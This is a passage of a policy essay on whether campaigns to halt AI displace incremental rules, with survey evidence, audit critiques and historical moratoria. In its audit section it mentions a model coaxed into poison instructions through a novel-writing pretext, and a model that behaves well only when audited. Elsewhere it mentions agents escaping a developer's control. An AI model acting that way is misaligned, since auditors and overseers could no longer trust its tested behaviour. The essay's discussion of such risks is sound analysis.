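The argument holds only if companies believe a halt could happen, because they have no reason to make concessions to prevent a ban they expect to fail. In 2023, the laboratories could ignore the pause letter without consequence. A bill that has passed a legislature is a more credible threat. California's path from SB 1047 to the milder SB 53 is consistent with the bargaining argument, but SB 1047 was itself detailed regulation rather than a pause, and some of the industry opposed SB 53 too.

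The timing of Amodei's proposals only weakly supports the idea that companies are bargaining. He asked for a federal regulator three months before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, so he cannot have been reacting to it. The prospect of something stricter may have influenced his November outline, but the attack on Hugging Face may have influenced it too.

Bargaining also requires somebody to have the milder rule ready. The people who can organise a large protest for a halt are usually not the people who can supply the definitions, thresholds and reporting deadlines that a legislator needs. Elmore saw this as a division of labour in which campaigners would tell legislators what the public wants the law to achieve, and others would work out the wording.

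PauseAI argues that policy experts have written comprehensive proposals, but politicians face no group of voters who care enough about the danger to reward them for acting. At a conference that PauseAI held in the European Parliament, one member told the organisers that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. PauseAI has an interest in this diagnosis because it offers to build such a group of voters, but the polls make it plausible. Many people are worried, and neither US party has yet won them over. Labow reports that 39% of Americans trust neither party to handle AI well, more than trust either the Democrats (23%) or the Republicans (21%).

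Some organisations do both kinds of work. ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence and drafted Alex Sobel's bill in the UK. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied on the EU's AI Act before it organised the pause letter, and it followed the letter with its policy paper. How much the letter added to the lobbying is unclear, but an organisation that already knows the responsible officials, and has a text to offer when they ask what to do, can use the attention from a letter before it fades.

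If the Austrian results apply to AI, a moderate organisation can gain support by distancing itself from a radical one. The institute's lobbyists cannot credibly do this, because the letter came from their own employer. An official who found the letter alarmist may also discount the institute's technical advice. The members of the European Parliament had not written the letter, so they could criticise it and still use it.

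## Ways each strategy can undercut the other

Some of the angriest critics of the 2023 pause letter wanted more regulation of AI, and several had written research that the letter cited. They feared that a dramatic demand would draw attention away from present problems. Campaigners for a halt similarly worry that incremental rules may persuade people that the danger has already been dealt with.

### Distraction from present harms

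On 31 March 2023, DAIR (2023), an independent AI research institute, published a reply to the pause letter. It was written by the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 critique of large language models. They objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from existing harms, including worker exploitation, data theft on a huge scale, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few people's hands. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. One of the researchers, Margaret Mitchell, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

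Their claim that the letter addressed none of these harms was a little unfair, since the letter called for watermarking and for liability when AI causes harm. They acknowledged agreeing with some of its recommendations. But they were mainly complaining about what people would notice, and hardly any of the press coverage was about watermarks.

An article in The Conversation made the same charge about Canada. Artists and civil liberties groups there had written two open letters about AI, and neither had received as much attention as the letter calling for a pause. The writer also feared that worries about long-term risks would help rush a flawed AI bill through Parliament. The bill instead lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

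*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises. Talk of extinction supposedly attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. A further premise is that these effects distract people from the harms AI causes today.

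Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either step. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth than warnings of extinction. Politicians also continued to address present harms. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several Californian bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not a neutral assessment.

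California's legislature spent time on SB 1047 and still passed the deepfake bills, so it evidently had time for both. This is stronger evidence than the veto, which shows only that the governor was not distracted. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that some trade-offs are possible. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data may help a lot with present harms but do little to prevent extinction.

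#### The survey experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether these narratives distract individuals from those harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third recruited Americans, and the second recruited equal numbers of Americans and Britons.

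Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how serious they would be.

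The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings. Capability is rated from 1 to 5, and the other two from 1 to 10. Because the researchers tested dozens of hypotheses, some results would look significant by chance, so "significant" here means that a result remained significant after a correction for this.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
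|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28, significant | Not reported | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18, significant | Not reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Not measured | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm | Not measured | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

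If the headlines had distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows would be negative. Only one is, and that effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with a larger sample. In the third study, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss bias or job losses, but it does not quite test what the critics feared in 2023. By 2024 the control group had probably already seen a year of alarming headlines, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines. Participants could also give both kinds of harm a high score, so they did not have to choose between them.

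Institutions often do have to choose, because a committee that spends a morning on extinction cannot spend it on biased hiring software, and a foundation can give each dollar only once. Famous scientists may also get meetings with ministers that would have gone to other people, even if no voter changes their mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

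In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, citing the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

#### Money and agendas

The limited evidence about institutions is mixed. The Ford Foundation, a major funder of work on AI's present harms, gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after the pause letter. This raised its annual support from about $330,000 to $550,000. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for similar work.

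These grants make it unlikely that the letter caused a sudden loss of funding. It could still have had a smaller effect. ChatGPT had made every kind of AI work more fashionable, so the groups might have received even more if nobody had talked about extinction. Foundations also take months to decide, so some of the 2023 grants may have been in preparation before the letter.

The UK's AI safety summit in November 2023 fits the charge better. Three of its four round tables on risk were about subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The government said other international processes and national governments were already dealing with present harms. That division of labour was reasonable if those processes were getting enough attention, which the critics doubted.

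Distraction may also hurt the campaigners. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that public concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and supports this with a message test on 1,063 people. If that is right, campaigners who talk mainly about extinction miss out on support they could have won by talking about present harms. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigns, so they have relevant experience but also an interest in the result.

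### Lost credibility

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of Inflection, accused the letter's organisers of "virtue signaling" and of acting as if only they cared about humanity. "It hurts the cause," he told Axios. He thought they had lost credibility with developers, whose help they would need to achieve their aims. Inflection was developing large models, so the proposed pause would also have applied to Hoffman's company.

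If the 2023 letter did damage its organisers' credibility with developers, the effect does not seem to have lasted. By 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the heads of several companies had endorsed versions of Amodei's plan to slow down. But they may have supported these later proposals because of the attack on Hugging Face, or because the proposals required less of developers than the letter did. Nobody can tell from this whether developers would have supported a slowdown sooner without the letter.

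Campaigners may also lose credibility if the disasters they warn about don't happen when expected. The letter gave no date for a disaster, but other warnings did. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, a policy paper from the campaign group ControlAI, wrote that many experts thought extreme dangers could plausibly emerge within two to five years, a period that ends in late 2028. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a developer can lose control of its agents, as campaigners had warned, though it was far from the extinction they fear. If nothing worse has happened by 2029, officials will have some reason to discount the next warning, even though "could plausibly" was never a firm prediction.

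Demands that everyone ignores may also do harm. Some people who share the campaigners' fears argued in 2023 that a pause is bad politics for this reason. They preferred to ask for a rule barring companies from releasing an unusually large model unless they can prove it is safe. Such a rule sounds like ordinary product safety, and it lets supporters say they favour progress.

Other campaigners replied that if nobody can yet prove that such a model is safe, the rule amounts to a pause under another name. They also noted that the movements against nuclear power and genetically modified crops openly opposed the technology itself. They are right about the content of the rule, but this doesn't rebut the political argument, because voters and legislators may accept a policy under one name and reject it under another. More Americans support regulation than a pause, though the gap is modest.

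### Organised opposition

Calls for a halt can also give opponents of regulation something to organise against. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) describes the warnings of 2023 as a "technopanic", an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. It accepts that AI poses real risks, but argues that extreme rhetoric crowds out sensible discussion and pushes policymakers towards rules that would stop useful innovation. Thierer works for the R Street Institute and Barkley for the Abundance Institute, think tanks that favour light regulation.

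Their examples include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who wrote in Time magazine that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They also include the journalist Michael Cuenco, who called for an indefinite ban on AI and named it after a war against computers in the *Dune* novels, and Max Tegmark, whose institute had asked for a six-month pause. Grouping such different proposals together makes it easier to dismiss the milder ones, which is how a negative radical flank effect would work.

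However, the technopanic argument is odd evidence that calls for a pause backfire. If Weiss-Blatt and colleagues are right that frightening rhetoric leads to stringent rules, many campaigners would welcome that result. The rhetoric would backfire only if it provoked stronger opposition than support.

It is hard to say how much of the opposition to AI rules pause campaigners provoked. Parts of the industry opposed both SB 1047 and the milder SB 53, neither of which included a pause. Businesses usually resist rules that cost them money, and they would probably have opposed these bills even if nobody had mentioned a pause. Blaming campaigners would require evidence that the opposition gained money, members or votes because of them.

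### False reassurance

Incremental rules could weaken the case for a halt. If a government passes a weak rule, and companies comply and advertise the fact, the public and legislators may conclude that the problem is under control. A stronger proposal may then fail because it no longer seems necessary. This can happen only if people trust the weak rule and that trust reduces their support for something better.

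There is a good case that many rules are weak. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the present approach to auditing AI is insufficient and can be "actively harmful". Companies that audit themselves can easily use the results for "safety-washing", or looking safe without being safe. Voluntary schemes such as Microsoft's framework for responsible AI offer an "illusion of responsibility" and keep regulators out.

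One of their objections applies to outside audits too. Suppose an auditor finds that a model explains how to make a poison if the user pretends to be writing a novel. The company trains the model to refuse that request, and the auditor tests it again and issues a clean report. Other tricks may still work, but the public learns only that the model passed. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report the original failure even after the company has fixed it, as financial auditors report a false statement in a company's books.

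They also worry that audits could make AI systems more dangerous. A company that keeps testing and retraining a model against the same simple audit may end up with one that behaves well only when it is being audited. They describe this as a risk rather than something auditors have observed. A numerical limit can similarly give the company an incentive to get as close to the limit as it can without going over.

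Research on existing audits gives some support to these concerns:

- *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) criticises New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software, which gives auditors a reason to be only as independent as the law requires.
- *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) warns that the EU AI Act relies too much on internal audits, so that companies can claim to have met legal and ethical standards when nobody outside can check.
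- *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), on audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, notes that vague standards, or standards written by the party under audit, can make an inadequate system look more credible.

Miotti and Wasil make the same kind of argument about voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. They give five objections, which can be partly checked against later events.

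| Objection in 2023 | What Anthropic's policy later showed |
|---|---|
| The company may continue until someone proves a model dangerous | Partly answered: by 2025 the company had to add safeguards if it could not rule out the danger |
| Nobody outside can enforce the promise | Confirmed: Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in February 2026 |
| The safeguards for the most capable systems do not exist | Largely confirmed: Anthropic said it could not achieve some of them alone |
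| Companies need not specify what they will do about a dangerous model | Not true of Anthropic, which had specified when it would pause |
| The tests cannot cover every danger | Supported: Anthropic found its tests often ambiguous |

Their objections have held up fairly well, but they show only that the promises were weak, not that the promises made anyone relax. Miotti and Wasil themselves cite a poll in which 82% of respondents did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, which suggests that the public is hard to reassure. In September 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for eight months, most Americans still thought AI was developing too quickly, though probably few had heard of the law.

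Legislators are more likely to know which rules exist, and a tired committee may be glad to consider the matter closed. The record of the US states fits either view. Illinois required audits after California settled for transparency, so a weak law did not end the demand for stronger ones. But no state has passed a law that allows a dangerous model to be kept off the market.

Opponents of strict rules can also argue that a rule would give false reassurance. Newsom did so when he vetoed SB 1047 because it didn't cover smaller models, though the law he later signed doesn't cover them either. The possibility of false reassurance is therefore a reason to prefer a pause to a rule, or a strong rule to a weak one, only if someone shows which of them people would trust too much.

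Most of these critics do not want fewer rules either. Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board to keep revising AI audit standards, like the boards that set accounting standards. Brundage and colleagues, who fear that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", suggest that a supervisor could have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, and could fine auditors who seriously break the rules. Miotti and Wasil, by contrast, want a global limit on computing power, and would allow the most advanced research only inside one international institution.

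### Candour and moderation

Some people who work on incremental rules believe that AI development should stop but don't say so, because they think a halt is impossible and that officials would take them less seriously if they asked for one. Leahy and Gabe, who campaign for an immediate stop, called this lying in a 2023 essay. In their view, hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, even if everything the person says is true.

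Leahy and Gabe also think it is bad strategy. When they asked politicians and investors to support a halt, they often heard that most AI safety experts disagreed with them. They suspect that many of those experts privately agree, and that the experts' silence makes the honest position look extreme. They complain that Amodei used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. A moderate proposal can thus weaken a call for a halt even if nobody adopts the proposal.

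Readers of the essay raised two good objections. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, which is more likely to pass, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Others may be quiet about a halt because they don't want one, and Leahy and Gabe's standard could lead people to assume that anyone who disagrees is secretly lying.

The minimum-wage example suggests a more workable rule. Advocates need not open every meeting by demanding a halt, but they should give their real view when asked. One reader cited Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 as a failure to do this. Altman had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When senators asked about this, he first talked about jobs. When pressed, he said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world",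 without mentioning extinction.

Counting the names on an open letter can lead politicians to overestimate how many experts want a pause. Many of the early signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not expect one, and some disagreed with the text. Politicians who listen only to quiet rule-writers might instead underestimate support for a pause.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defends moderate work on different grounds in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. He spends much of his time persuading AI companies to adopt cheap safety measures. The staff he talks to know the technology well, so they notice if he bluffs, and he often learns from them. He can also see whether they do what he asked. A campaigner for radical change mostly addresses people who know little about AI, and competing for their attention rewards confidence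 and slogans more than accuracy.

Shlegeris doesn't claim that moderates have the better overall strategy, and he says he is excited about many radical projects. He agrees that moderates can become too friendly with AI companies, and he thinks working inside one poses substantial risks to a person's judgement.

Yudkowsky replied that moderates have their own bias because their social circle rewards opinions that sound reasonable. He cited a forecast from around 2021, popular among moderates, whose median date for human-level AI was 2050. His point is useful because moderates can also lose credibility through bad predictions. But he showed the sort of carelessness Shlegeris had warned about when he misdescribed another moderate report and another participant had to correct him.

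Another commenter pointed out that having moderate beliefs is different from using moderate methods. This distinction removes most of Shlegeris's conflict with Leahy and Gabe. A researcher can spend the week helping a company monitor its models and still say publicly that the company should stop building them. The researcher may lose access as a result, because a company can refuse to work with its critics. Some people have accepted that risk, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill while working on safety at OpenAI.

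### Conflicts over substance and competition for resources

More money or legislative time would resolve only some of these disputes. In Open Future's *AI is already out there. We need commons-based governance, not a moratorium* (2023), Alek Tarkowski argued that people worried about safety should want models and their training data to be open to inspection. Supporters of a strict pause usually want the most capable models kept closed, because nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public. A government with unlimited staff would still have to choose between these positions. It could open the training data while restricting the model, but that would not completely satisfy either side.

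Larger budgets for both organisations would not fully settle DAIR's dispute with the Future of Life Institute. DAIR's researchers reject the idea that today's systems are a step towards powerful digital minds, and they don't want a few scientists and executives to set the priorities. But both organisations support watermarking and holding companies responsible for harm, so they could support the same bill on those points.

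Competition for resources is easier to fix, at least in principle. If a parliamentary committee has only one adviser who understands AI, a bill on superintelligence may delay a bill on software used in hiring, even though nobody opposes either. A second adviser would help both. The two strategies can also share staff, since an expert who can define a training threshold for a standard can also define one for a moratorium bill.

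To show that one strategy really displaces the other, researchers would have to find out what would have happened without it.

| Suspected effect | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Calls for a halt take money from work on present harms | Funders with fixed budgets move grants after a campaign, and their records give the campaign as the reason |
| Calls for a halt take legislators' time | Committees drop or delay other AI bills more often than committees in similar places with no such campaign |
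| Calls for a halt take staff | Specialists leave work on present harms for the campaign, and their old posts stay empty |
| Weak rules reduce support for strong ones | People told about an existing weak law support a stricter one less than a randomly chosen group who were not told |
| Moderate advocates make a halt look extreme | Officials who hear experts' private views support a halt more than officials who hear only their public proposals |

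Nobody appears to have published a study of any of these. The fourth would be the cheapest, since it needs only a survey experiment like those of Hoes and Gilardi, with SB 53 or the White House accord in place of the headlines. Comparing committees would be harder, because campaigners concentrate on places where legislators are already interested in AI.

An analysis of Google searches from January 2022 to late 2023 comes closest to a measurement over time. It estimated how interest in extinction from AI affected searches for 14 topics, people and organisations associated with present harms, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For most, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Searches about copyright fell somewhat when interest in extinction rose, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League increased by about as much. But these estimates are reliable only if no outside event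 affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a period with so much AI news. Google searches are also only loosely related to what foundations fund or committees put on their agendas.

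## What earlier moratoria in science and weapons led to

Nobody has directly measured whether calls to stop AI displace rules on it, but the results of older moratoria have had years or decades to emerge. The 2023 pause letter argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies, citing gain-of-function research and changes to the human germline among its examples. Two other useful cases are recombinant DNA, the best-known scientific moratorium, and autonomous weapons, on which the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter eight years before its pause letter. The cases differ in who asked for the halt, who controlled the activity, whether outsiders could see breaches, what would end the halt, and what rule replaced it.

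### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. In the 1970s they usually copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so they feared that a cancer gene or resistance to antibiotics might spread from a laboratory to the public.

The first halt involved a single laboratory, Paul Berg's at Stanford, which in 1971 voluntarily put off a plan to insert DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a history of the episode, rapid progress soon overtook this moratorium. Janet Mertz, a student in Berg's group, had discovered that a certain enzyme leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, which made the technique much simpler, and other laboratories could then do what Berg's had put off.

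In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including the scientists who had developed the method, therefore published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). It asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. A biologist could tell from this description whether her next experiment was affected, whereas a laboratory could not tell this from the 2023 AI letter.

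The Berg letter also proposed that the halt end once scientists understood the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee that would study the risks and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that the danger was potential, not demonstrated, and that good research might be lost.

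The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that although many scientists protested, everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories to check compliance, but a scientist who broke the moratorium would have gained little without publishing the result, which would have exposed the breach.

#### The tiers of containment

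About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume with suitable precautions. Their report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), matched four levels of containment to the estimated risk, with each level adding to the precautions of the one before.

| Risk | Experiments | Main precautions added |
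|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be minimal | Lab coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the organism much more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or disrupts ecosystems | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
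| High | Potentially severe harm to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air, thoroughly tested bacteria that cannot spread |

For example, a scientist who wanted to copy random pieces of monkey DNA needed moderate containment and weakened bacteria, because the DNA of warm-blooded animals was more likely to contain hidden viruses that infect humans. Frog DNA normally needed only low containment. Once the scientist had fully characterised a piece of monkey DNA and found it harmless, she could move it to a lower containment level. A few experiments remained off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins.

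The scientists at Asilomar deliberately set strict standards at first and expected to change them as they learned more. NIH turned their scheme into guidelines and issued them on 23 June 1976, according to its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). This was 23 months after the Berg letter, compared with 41 months for the European AI standard EN 18286. The guidelines had their own four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4.

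Institutions that took NIH money had to follow its guidelines on recombinant DNA research. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies adopted the guidelines and most companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered a law extending them to private industry but never passed one.

#### How NIH relaxed the rules

NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines underwent a major revision in December 1978, after a struggle that Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a historical study, notes that the revision shifted the burden of proof towards those who wanted special precautions. NIH later exempted some types of experiment from the guidelines and left more of the reviewing to local committees.

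By 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, which was a good reason to relax the rules. But researchers also pushed for looser rules, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes coordinated efforts by NIH and EMBO, the European organisation of molecular biologists, to relax the American guidelines. Researchers thus helped both to write and to weaken the rules that restrained them, which would look like regulatory capture if the risks had turned out to be real.

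The guidelines have lasted much longer than the moratorium. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing them after nearly 50 years with a policy that covers all biohazards and eases the requirements for low-risk research.

#### What Asilomar left out

Historians have criticised how narrow the discussion was. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how early worries about the effects of genetic engineering on society narrowed to the health risks from cancer viruses. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that when the Berg letter appeared, people were also asking whether it was ethical to move genes between species and whether the method would lead to the genetic engineering of humans. The summary statement answered neither question and left for later the problems that might arise from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture.

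The narrow scope probably helped the scientists agree. Biologists can test whether a weakened bacterium survives outside the laboratory, but no experiment can settle whether humans should redesign themselves. That question came back decades later with genome editing.

The public was also largely absent. Apart from some lawyers and journalists, the participants were scientists, most of whom wanted to get on with the research. Residents had more say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council asked Harvard and MIT in July 1976 to hold off on the riskier experiments for three months. A board of residents with no expertise in the field studied the matter and recommended allowing the work under NIH's rules, with some extra safeguards. Involving the public there delayed the riskier experiments by a few months but did not lead to a ban.

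### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters viruses and other agents in ways that can make them more dangerous, partly to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In January 2012, after two teams had made a bird flu virus that spread between ferrets, influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to a year. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies* links this decision to safety incidents at federal laboratories.

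The US government could enforce the pause on gain-of-function research because it was paying for the research. It had also made lifting the pause conditional on a new policy for such work. In 2017 the White House issued guidance for reviewing risky proposals, and any department that adopted a suitable review could resume funding, according to the US health department's official account (ASPR, *History of Research Oversight Policies*). NIH lifted its pause on 19 December 2017, after 38 months (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017).

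The new framework required a special review before the health department funded work that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists only four projects, two of which the pause had interrupted. The list may be short because few scientists proposed dangerous work, or because agencies referred too little of it for review.

A dispute about COVID-19 shows that it can be hard to decide what counts as a breach. NIH had funded a study of bat coronaviruses that involved the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and some critics argued that the 2014 pause should have covered it. NIH reportedly concluded that the project did not meet the criteria for the pause or the 2017 review (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The government had the grant documents, so the disagreement was mainly about what the definitions covered.

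The rules have since become much stricter. A broader policy followed in 2024, and a presidential order in May 2025 suspended federally funded research that might be dangerous. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier frameworks and banned federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. An independent body must check that borderline proposals do not meet the policy's definition of such research.

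If a federally funded project might meet the definition at any time, the 2026 policy requires the lead researcher to halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Researchers or institutions that fail to comply can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the definition depends partly on whether the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences", which leaves much to judgement. The American Society for Microbiology complained that the categories are so broad that the ban will impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

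The policy also acknowledges its main gap. Stopping all such work in the United States, including privately funded research, would require a new statute.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so the child's descendants may inherit the changes. In 2017 a committee of the US national academies concluded that the technique was not ready but might be permissible later, for serious diseases and under strict conditions (KEDT, *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK*, 2017). The following year the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that two girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

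In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on pregnancies with edited embryos. Governments would allow none for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow them if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, and established that its own society broadly agreed. Laboratory research could continue. The terms were precise, but the signatories controlled few of the clinics that might break them.

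Two expert bodies, neither of which could bind a government, then recommended conditions instead of a moratorium. In 2020 a commission of the US academies and Britain's Royal Society said that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could make precise changes reliably. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee proposed a system of oversight, including a register of research and a way to report misconduct. The WHO set up this committee before the *Nature* article appeared, so He's experiment did more than the call to bring it about.

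National laws are the main restraint on creating gene-edited babies. Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that 70 countries have laws that treat the practice as too dangerous. Hunt also describes two new studies that edited human embryos with base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA and avoids some of the damage that older methods cause. Safety was the easiest ground for agreement, so safer methods will probably weaken the consensus against the practice.

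Commercial interest in heritable gene editing is growing too. Three start-ups were considering it in 2025, according to Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, though one has since closed and a co-founder has started another. In May 2025 three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on the technology. Their members have a commercial reason to favour restraint, because they develop treatments that patients do not pass on to their children, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business.

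Seven years after the *Nature* article, there is still no binding global rule on heritable genome editing, and governments are still working out their positions. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on the subject from its 2024 guidelines after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and a wider consultation began in October 2026 (Wits University, *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing*, 2026). The same month, the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for standards with credible international oversight (Fingerlakes1.com, *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026).

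### Autonomous weapons

In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, which select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The researchers could refuse to build these weapons, as many later pledged to do, but armed forces decided whether to buy and use them.

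Governments had begun discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations before the letter, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has separate protocols on particular weapons, and in 1995 its members added one banning blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. Few governments thought they needed blinding lasers, but many see autonomy as a military advantage.

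The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. Its five-day review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed starting negotiations on them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible set of rules. But the mandate creates no new restrictions, and weapons with autonomous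 functions have meanwhile appeared in several wars.

Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on negotiating an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Supporters of a landmine ban took a similar route in the 1990s after consensus talks disappointed them. The resulting treaty has many members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

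Inspectors would also find a ban hard to verify. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire may look the same as one that does not, because the difference can be in the software. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how involved humans were in a particular attack.

### Which halts turned into rules

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Heritable genome editing | Autonomous weapons |
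|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the halt | Leading researchers in the field | US government | Scientists and ethicists | AI researchers, campaigners and many states |
| Who controlled the activity | The researchers and their funders | Researchers and their funders | Scientists and clinics, under national law | Armed forces and arms makers |
| Could outsiders see breaches? | Mostly, on publication | Partly; definitions were disputed | Mainly if someone disclosed them | Rarely |
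| What would end the halt | Better knowledge of the hazards or ways to contain them | A new federal policy | About five years, then national decisions | Nothing; the aim was a lasting ban |
| What followed | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Review framework, 2017; funding ban, 2026 | Expert recommendations; national bans remain | Talks until 2028 |

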